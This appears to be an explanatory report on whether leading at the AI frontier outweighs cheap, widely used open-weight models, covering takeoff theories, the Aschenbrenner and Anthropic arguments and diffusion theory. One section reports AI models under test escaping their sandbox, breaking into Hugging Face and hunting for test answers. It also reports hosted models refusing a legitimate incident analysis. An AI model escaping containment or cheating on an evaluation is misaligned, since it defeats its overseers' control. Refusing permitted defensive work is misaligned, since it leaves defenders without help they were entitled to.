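# The value of leading in AI as systems approach superintelligence, and whether cheap models can replace it

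## What the frontier is and what being behind means

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. As of December 2026, a few American companies make the models at the frontier. Other developers, many of them Chinese, are some months behind. They usually charge less, and some let anyone download their models. Some people think this lead matters more as AI becomes more powerful, above all for states. Others think that cheap models a few months old, once everybody uses them, bring more wealth and influence than the best model does.

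### Models, tokens and compute

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. A model's abilities are stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest models have trillions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so who can run it depends largely on whether its maker publishes them.

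The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the maker's service or a licensed provider's. The best known American models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. "Open source" usually means more than this. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, reserves the term in his lecture *Open Language Models* for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla, a longtime advocate of open software, reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the information about data that the standard definition requires. Open-weight models are also not always free to use. The licence of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to it and pass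 $20 million in revenue. Whoever runs the model also has to pay for the computers.

Sellers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. They quote prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A job with 300,000 tokens of input documents and 40,000 tokens of output analysis would cost $1 on Kimi (60 cents for input and 40 cents for output) and $2 on Claude. But if Kimi needed twice as many tokens to finish the job, the saving would disappear.

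Compute is the processing capacity, chiefly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. A developer pays for training once per model, before it has anything to sell. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers or work from it, costs money every time anyone uses it. With more compute for inference, a developer can serve more customers, or let one customer run many copies at once or have a model work longer on a hard problem. Developers can also add more training to an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on post-training, the stage in which a developer takes a model already trained on a mass of general data and trains it further on particular kinds of task.

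A developer that is behind can gain some of a stronger model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, without doing all of the original research. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China develop powerful open-weight models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with those models, so it would gain commercially from such controls whatever their merits.

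The last two terms describe where AI may be heading. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

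In US government documents, "superintelligence" now has another meaning. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on September 29, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. A film recommender would qualify. This report always uses "superintelligence" in its older, much narrower sense.

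### Months, points and ratios

Suppose a leading company's model scores 60 on a test on June 1, and a rival's model first scores 60 on August 30. The rival's lag is 90 days. By then the leader has a newer model that scores 66, so the gap is 6 points. A customer or a general can't learn from either number how much more the better model can do. They need something like a ratio. For example, if the leader's model can finish programming jobs that take a person twelve hours, and the rival's only jobs that take six, the leader's can handle jobs twice as long.

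These three measures can move in different directions because converting between them depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In the example, the leader gained 6 points in 90 days. If progress becomes twice as fast and the follower stays 90 days behind, the gap grows from 6 points to 12. As models approach the top score on a test, however, the gap in points shrinks even if the gap in ability does not.

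Mozilla's report provides figures for converting a lag in months into a gap in capability. It uses measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure, and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time halved to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3. Mozilla interpreted its figures to mean that either kind of model would do for tasks under eight hours, and that neither would for tasks over twelve. If that is right, the lead mattered only for tasks between eight and twelve hours, though that range moves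 upward as both kinds of model improve.

Point gaps on different indexes also can't be compared directly. Willison reported in October that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on its main index, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. In early December, the same Chinese model was 31 points behind a newer American leader on another of the firm's indexes, which is designed for comparisons over time. Because the two indexes use different scales, these figures don't mean that the gap became ten times as large.

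Even a lag in days depends on when one stops counting. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The second figure is larger only because it includes the 29 days since the release, so only the first is a lag in the sense defined above.

### Who is where in December 2026

In Raschka's comparison, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on December 3, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. The leading closed models had reached Ergo's score about three months before they reached Kimi's. So the United States leads overall with its closed models, while China leads among open models. Chinese open models trail the frontier by roughly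 as much time as they lead American open models.

All of this describes the public frontier, which counts only released models. Companies test models before releasing them and sometimes hold them back, and Raschka points out that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A follower could therefore be further behind the best existing model than public comparisons can show, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

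### Five dates

The current argument developed in less than two years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems in writing before answering. It was about four months behind the best closed model by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek publishes its models under a permissive licence, so other firms could build on R1 and sell the result.

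On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading labs, disclosed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how the news pushed the Trump administration into a new role as gatekeeper for the industry.

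Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on July 16. Within a day, it had replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for website coding, the first time a Chinese model had led it, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Western analysts had mostly agreed that Chinese models were at least six months behind, and Bonik Barta's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* noted that K3's results undermined that consensus. One coding ranking is weak evidence of general parity, and Mozilla found that Fable 5 kept a clear lead over K3 in professional knowledge work. Still, anyone could soon download a model that came close to the best American ones on many popular tests.

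The heads of the leading laboratories then called for slower development. On September 12, Amodei published his essay in favour of pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya questioned the motive, reading the essay as a case for stopping open models and concentrating power in Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

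Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on October 23 and released the weights on November 4. In the company's own comparison, the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Companies can choose tests that favor their own models, but the independent score from Artificial Analysis also placed Kimi K3.1 Pro behind only Opus 5.5. Willison wrote that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had scored so highly relative to the frontier before.

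### Commercial and strategic value

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "value" in two senses. One is commercial value, the money a model earns for its seller and earns or saves for its users. Buyers compare what a model can do with what it costs, so a firm that wants its invoices sorted has little reason to pay more for the leading model if a cheaper one can do the job. When Kimi K3 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning the cost of using models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

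Strategic value is what AI allows a state to do to its rivals, or to stop them from doing to it, so it depends on how the state's AI compares with theirs. A model that can break into well-defended networks is worth most while the rival lacks the same model and has not had time to repair its software. An open-weight model, however good or cheap, does not by itself give a state an edge over an adversary who can download it too, though the adversary may make worse use of it.

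A model can have a lot of strategic value and little commercial value, or the reverse. Mythos Preview had obvious strategic value while it was still unreleased. Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the opposite case. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. If this worked as the company says, the model kept the coding ability that customers pay for but lost some of the hacking ability that an attacker would want.

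The Chinese government also has to weigh the two against each other. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, which helps Chinese models spread abroad. But according to CNAS, the Commerce Ministry had already met with Alibaba and two other developers to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by not releasing them to the public.

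The two kinds of value are connected, since sales help pay for the compute that trains the next frontier model, and a country whose companies lose their customers may later lose the lead too. Two questions remain: whether leading matters more as AI grows more capable, and whether a low price can make up for not leading. Because the two kinds of value differ, a company choosing a model to write its software and a defence ministry worried about its networks could reasonably answer both questions differently.

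## The case that a lead counts for more as AI grows more capable

In most technologies a lead wears off. Rivals buy the product, take it apart and hire some of the engineers, and a few years later they can make it too. Those who think AI will be different usually argue in four steps:

1. More capable AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself.
2. Whoever has the best AI therefore improves it fastest, so a lead of a few months becomes a growing lead in ability.
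3. Greater ability produces better weapons, better intelligence about rivals and a more productive industry.
4. Past some point, rivals can no longer respond.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine". They point out that the doctrine also assumes the operators of a superintelligence could control it. If they couldn't, they would gain nothing by building it first.

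### Bostrom and the speed of takeoff

The argument uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", which is a very high bar. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, notes that the bar depends on what everyone else has, since technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the dominant power may have to be safe from any present or future attack.

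Bostrom argues that whether anyone gets such an advantage depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond humanity's combined abilities. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to gain that advantage.

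A takeoff of months or years could go either way, and here Bostrom relies on the premise that AI improves AI. At a point he calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and progress speeds up. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and one project is six months ahead. The leader finishes in month 12. The rival, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover in month 15, three months after the leader has superintelligence. But with a lead of two months, about the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out, the rival would be a month past the crossover when the leader finished, and would finish two months later.

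Critics mostly accepted that a fast takeoff would give the leader a decisive advantage, but doubted that takeoff would be fast. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change would give someone such an advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output. This objection is much weaker when the leader is the United States or China, which already has a large share of the world's military power and output. KatjaGrace added that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the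 world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Others tried to make the argument work without a fast takeoff. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to the objection that when progress is gradual, other projects are always only slightly less powerful than the leader and can band together against it. A few months later, Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* reported an important flaw in one of the key arguments. The case for the value of a lead therefore depends heavily on the speed of takeoff.

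### When months might be decisive

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how a fast takeoff might happen. It would start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work of a human expert. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that a leading laboratory with AGI could soon run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred it employed when he wrote. Better methods were already making AI about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of about 100,000 over ten years. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could make that much progress in a year or less.

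He assumes that a million times as many researchers would get ten times as much out of the chips used for experiments, by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments. He does not expect them to work a million times as fast, because they would all have to share the same chips. The tenfold figure is an educated guess, and the speed of the later progress he describes depends on it. He also concedes that the last few parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would cause a delay of a couple of years. The most compelling objection he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading laboratories' progress if more research effort helps so much.

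Aschenbrenner's best-known claim is that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He makes this conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and go from human level to far beyond it within months. Otherwise, he mostly writes about leads of one to three years.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how ability becomes military power. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But by his estimate the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war just as one-sided, because superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

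The Gulf War comparison leaves out the time needed to build weapons and train soldiers. The coalition had already built its guided bombs and night sights in quantity and trained soldiers to use them, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would at first have mostly designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots could build factories and weapons very quickly, or that hacking alone could shut down an enemy's forces. Hacking is the more plausible route for a lead of only a few months, because it needs no factories. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even nuclear weapons, but that claim goes well beyond what the Gulf War can support, since Iraq had none.

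He also values a lead because it gives a country time to be careful. A country two years ahead could delay for six months to make its systems safe and still be well ahead, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. This reason for wanting a lead doesn't require a plan to dominate anyone, but it holds only if the leader actually slows down.

Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in some of this. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched his own AGI investment fund alongside the essays.

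Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept most of the same premises but reject the race. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They add that even without explosive improvement, the first mover's advantage might last for years "or indefinitely" if its AI improved faster than its rivals' did.

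They also divide military superiority into two levels, which helps because people often mean different things by "decisive". A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most respects, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. If it had a "strategic monopoly", even their nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. A lead could easily be large enough to give a state subnuclear dominance without giving it a strategic monopoly.

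Despite these premises, Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a crash programme, because China would not wait for the United States to finish and could attack or sabotage the project. They also think that whoever starts a full-speed loop of AI improving AI would probably lose control of it. Opposing a crash programme is a change for Wang at least. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he had spent years telling Washington that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to win it.

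### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the argument more cautiously in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 just after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, it would be unable to build AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, and for a time only the United States and its allies would have it. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but he thought a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because such systems can help make smarter ones.

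Amodei explains in the same essay why cheaper training may help followers less than it seems to. In his example, a $10 million model might solve 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model 60%. If someone finds a way to halve the cost, a follower can reach 40% for $5 million. But a leader who learns the same method can still spend $100 million and get a model that would have cost $200 million before. Amodei expects companies to use their savings this way because better models are worth so much. If he is right and the leader keeps outspending the followers, cheap models will keep getting better without catching up.

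The company's own statement, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), is more confident. Published on May 14, it describes two possible worlds in 2028, one in which the United States and its allies are far ahead of China and one in which the two are neck and neck. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning which countries develop the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or how well a country uses AI in its businesses and government;
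- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, or whether a country stays politically stable while AI changes its economy.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first. It expects the capability of the best models to cause the largest changes in the balance of power, and sees capability as a main reason customers choose one country's AI over another's. On this view, a country that leads on intelligence also gets a head start in adoption and distribution.

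Anthropic wants the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, a large increase from its estimate at the time of several months or more. In its favourable scenario, an American laboratory releases a much more capable model in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview as an example of why that would matter. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, it says, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure before anyone else had access. Anthropic thinks a government can deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks.

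The argument is that a lead grows through compute. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to train models efficiently, which makes every chip it owns more productive. As models do more of the research themselves, the laboratory with the best model and the most chips should extend its lead faster. Anthropic concludes that a compute advantage turns into an algorithmic advantage and then into a durable lead. Each step is plausible, but a rival can learn a new method by reading a paper, hiring a researcher or distilling a model, without repeating the experiments behind it. This is why Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation as well as restrict chips.

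Anthropic also concedes a point that weakens its ranking of the four fronts. If China put near-frontier AI to use faster and more thoroughly than democracies did, and spread cheap, subsidised AI around the world, it could gain advantages that "overcome an intelligence deficit". This is roughly what happens in the unfavourable scenario. Chinese models are still a few months behind, but Chinese companies and security services adopt them quickly. Huawei and Alibaba data centres abroad run cheaper, second-tier models on older chips, and China gains influence over the countries that rely on them. So by Anthropic's account, a lead of a few months is not enough if the rival uses its AI better. Amodei similarly warned in 2025 that China might take a commanding lead even from parity in AI, by directing more talent and money to military uses.

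Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It asks for controls on chips and distillation, which Amodei called for again in July, and for government help in exporting American AI, which would bring it customers. It has also used the idea of a runaway lead to raise money. In a pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch and quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That has not happened yet, at least among released models. Kimi K3 came out two months after the 2028 paper, and K3.1 Pro got even closer to the leading models. Anthropic could reply that the United States has not yet closed the loopholes it complained about, and that the subsequent cycles have barely begun.

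### A window, a widening lead and a lockout

The argument is easier to judge one claim at a time. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people usually debate whether to race and treat the underlying claims as background assumptions. Three of those claims are about the lead. The first country to reach some level of capability may have a window in which no other country has it. Its lead may then widen without further luck or effort. It may also be able to lock out every other country, permanently preventing them from catching up.

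| | Window | Widening lead | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | Yes, if takeoff speeds up | Possible, if the leader disables its rivals |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in an intelligence explosion | Likely, once someone has pulled away |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Yes, if China lacks chips | Possible | Not claimed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Possible | Possible, but rivals would try to prevent it |
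| Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes, of 12 to 24 months | Yes, through compute and algorithms | No, the contest has no finish line |

A lead can count for more as AI improves even if it never gets longer and the rival eventually gets every ability the leader has. This is the most modest version of the case and the easiest to defend. Suppose China is always nine months behind. The United States gets a new hacking ability in January and China gets it in October, and the same thing happens the following year with a better one. For nine months of each year, the United States can do something China can't. If each new ability is more dangerous than the last, those nine months are worth more each time.

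The value of a lead also depends on how fast its holder can act. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. Those fixes remain useful after rivals get similar models. But an army that needs two years to adopt a new system gains little from a nine-month lead.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a leader can hold a temporary advantage without shutting out its rival. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says the United States had to choose between attacking while its rival had no bomb and giving up the advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack, but the government did not. An attack might not have worked anyway. A commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group pointed out that the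 Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled it.

A lead widens only if AI speeds up research and the leader advances faster than followers can copy its work. Bostrom compares technological rivals to racing cyclists, who can ride in the leader's slipstream only if they stay close. A laboratory a few months behind can probably use most of what it learns about the leader's methods, while one several years behind may lack the chips or know-how to do so. This gives some support to Anthropic's aim of a much longer lead, because an 18-month lead might be easier to keep than a three-month one.

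Locking rivals out is a further step that the leader has to choose to take. A follower can fall further behind every year and still be strong enough to deter an attack. A leader with a huge but temporary advantage could also lock others out without ever widening its lead, if it used that time to disable their projects. Bostrom lists reasons a human government might hold back even then, including the cost, the risk of failure and the fear that a smaller group of insiders would seize power next. Aschenbrenner would rather negotiate. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it promise to stay out of China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules against its spread.

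## The case that cheap, widely used models count for more

The opposite view is that a country's economy gains from a technology when its factories, hospitals and offices use it, and that most of them don't need the best version. If so, a country where many firms use a good model should pull ahead of one where only laboratories and big companies use an excellent one.

A country can gain more from a weaker model than another gains from the best one if enough of its firms use it. Suppose the best model raises a firm's output by 30% but costs so much that only a tenth of one country's firms use it. If all firms are the same size, national output rises by 3%. In a second country, four firms in ten use a cheap, older model that raises a firm's output by only 20%, so national output rises by 8%. To match that without gaining users, the first country would need a model that raised the output of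 each firm using it by 80%.

### Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives this argument a historical basis in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which have uses in most industries, keep improving for a long time and lead to many other inventions. Ding thinks countries became great powers because these technologies spread through their economies faster than through their rivals'. Scholars used to explain the rise of great powers by leadership in the newest industries.

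One of his cases is the competition between the United States and Japan over computing. In the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, so Japan should have come out ahead if leading industries decided the outcome. But from the mid-1990s productivity growth picked up in the United States, while Japan's economy stagnated. In a June 2026 interview with the bank UBS, Ding said that American businesses had adopted computing more effectively. He thinks one decisive advantage was that the United States could draw on software engineers from all over the world, while Japan relied much more on its own.

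This example isn't conclusive. Japan's stock and property markets crashed in the early 1990s, which slowed growth for reasons that had little to do with computers. American companies also led in processors, software and the internet, so the United States was ahead in inventing much of the technology as well as using it.

For AI, Ding cares more about how many people in a country can do good-enough engineering than about how brilliant its best researchers are. His baseline is a developer who can take an open model, train it further on an industry's data and show how a particular company could use it. To measure diffusion, he would look at job advertisements and token use and ignore surveys in which 90% of businesses report using AI, because respondents exaggerate and interpret the question differently. That is a reason for caution about China's official goals of over 70% adoption in six key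 sectors by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 (Caixin Global, 2026). China could reach those rates without much change in how its firms work.

Ding expects the United States, not China, to win the "AI diffusion marathon". China is well behind richer economies in cloud computing and in digitising business records, and its companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes China's low cloud adoption as an obstacle. People who cite diffusion theory in favour of cheap Chinese models are therefore using only part of it. Ding agrees that use matters more than invention, but he doesn't think a low price is enough to get a technology used. He does worry about US restrictions on foreign students and cuts in support for higher education.

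The main objection to applying his theory to AI is that people had to improve steam engines and computers, whereas AI may be able to improve itself. Computers helped engineers design better chips but could not replace them. If AI can do AI research, that one use, inside a few laboratories, might matter more than all the others. In the example above, the first country's model might soon raise output by 80% or more, and the second country would fall behind even though four times as many of its firms used AI. Earlier technologies also took decades to spread, which gave latecomers time to learn, but they may have much less time with AI.

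Ding's supporters can reply that better models still have to reach users, and that hospitals and factories will not reorganise faster just because a laboratory is making faster progress. This is a good answer for economic growth but a weaker one for hacking, where a state may need only one intelligence agency to use the best model.

### Good enough and cheap

The current version of the argument draws more on Chinese manufacturing than on steam engines. American Affairs, a policy journal, points out that China became a peer competitor of the United States by selling good-enough products at very low prices, and predicts that China will surprise Americans again in AI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, makes the same comparison with cars and consumer electronics in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*. Chan estimates that Chinese models offer "something like 90%" of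 an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

It isn't clear what the 90% measures. A model that scores 90% as high as a leading model on a test may do nearly all of one customer's work and fail at most of another's. Routine work seldom needs the leading model's extra ability. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service chatbots.

The saving matters most to buyers with little money. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, cites reports that Indian companies are increasingly switching to Chinese models to contain costs. The paper describes this as an opportunity for India, which mostly uses AI that others develop, but also as a risk, because a country can come to depend on one supplier's technology. It recommends using both American and Chinese models while India builds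 its own applications and industrial data.

### The two loops

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, argues that wide use of cheap models makes them better, which leads to wider use. Without this effect, cheap models would be only a modest commercial success. Luong wrote the paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of economic ties with China.

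The first loop is digital:

1. A laboratory publishes a model's weights.
2. Other developers download the model, adapt it and publish many of the results, which are called derivatives.
3. Laboratories learn from the derivatives and from one another's models, so they don't each have to start from nothing.
4. The next models are better, and more developers download them.

By August 2025, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the American website where most developers share open models. By the end of that year, developers had published over 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese model Qwen, more than of any Western model. Kotasthane and colleagues put the number at over 200,000 in August 2026. The most downloaded model on the site in late 2025 was a Qwen derivative, a small video-captioning model made by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

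These counts exaggerate the amount of new work, since a compressed copy of a model counts as a derivative. The digital loop also helps anyone who can download the weights, including rivals. Meta used to be the leading American publisher of open models. Luong reports that the company moved towards closed models partly out of concern that Chinese laboratories had used its Llama models to speed up their own work.

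The second loop operates in factories, warehouses and robots. A factory takes an open model and trains a small version to do one job, such as spotting defects on a production line. The cameras on the line then record thousands of new examples, which the factory uses to improve the model. The better model can do harder jobs, which produce more data. In one factory in Guangdong, AI using such camera data cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

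Small models connect the two loops, because the digital loop supplies models to adapt and the physical loop puts them to use. Luong cites researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, who argue that small models can handle most of an AI agent's routine steps at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Small models also run on less advanced chips. American export controls mainly restrict the advanced chips laboratories need to train frontier models, so they do little to slow the physical loop.

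The evidence for the physical loop is thinner than the evidence for the digital one. Saving $140,000 a year shows that AI is useful in a factory, but not that a country's advantage compounds. Data about defects on one production line may improve only that factory's model. For the country's models to benefit, someone has to collect data from many companies, and in April 2025 a cofounder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai complained that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered". Someone who thinks the frontier matters more could add that a much more capable model might learn a new factory job from a few examples, which would make a large stock of old data less valuable.

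### What open weights offer besides a low price

Open models attract users for reasons besides price. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* lists openness, along with task performance, among the factors that matter most when users choose a model. Users who run a model on their own machines can keep their data there, train the model on their own records and decide what it may be used for. Nobody can raise the price, retire the version they rely on or cut off their access.

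Hugging Face learned the value of this in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the models had escaped from a restricted test environment and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the security test they were taking. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13. When Hugging Face began to investigate, it did not know who was behind the attack.

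Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log was full of real attack commands, and that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company's systems. The US Commerce Department had put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025, but an American company could still use a model that Z.ai had published.

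In this case a weaker model that would do the work was more useful than a stronger one whose safeguards blocked it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, went further, saying that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle. But Hugging Face itself wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Fortune (2026) notes that Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in giving that advice. A provider could also solve much of the problem by vetting defenders in advance and giving them a less restricted model.

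The incident also partly supports the case for leading in AI. One of the attacking models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, and the models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The Chinese model helped Hugging Face understand the break-in but did not prevent it. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) treats the case as a sign of how entangled the United States and China are, since an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped with the defence.

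Open weights have drawbacks as well. The largest models need expensive servers, so many users pay another company to run them and give up some of the privacy, though they can switch hosts and keep the same model. Luong also notes that Chinese models may censor political topics, and that the US standards agency NIST found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

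### How much influence free models buy

Luong expects that if developers around the world build on Chinese models, China will shape the design, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders. The Chinese government is also trying to use goodwill for diplomatic gain. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Xi announced an AI cooperation body of 29 countries and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

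But the independence that makes open weights attractive also limits what China gains from them. The Chinese government can't take back a model that an Indian company has downloaded. The maker of an open model doesn't automatically see what users do with it, so foreign use may bring in much less data than use of a closed service would. China would have more power over customers who need regular new versions or who rent Chinese cloud services. Kotasthane and colleagues think these customers could eventually find it expensive to switch, because they would have to rewrite software and retrain their adapted models, but judge that this kind of dependence is still at an early stage.

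### Why Chinese companies give models away

Giving away a product that cost a lot to make looks odd. Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. They offer five explanations, which can all be true at once:

- Chinese laboratories spend less on training, partly because they distil American models and build on each other's work.
- Successful open models bring China prestige.
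- Free models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices.
- State support and cheap capital let Chinese companies bear the losses.
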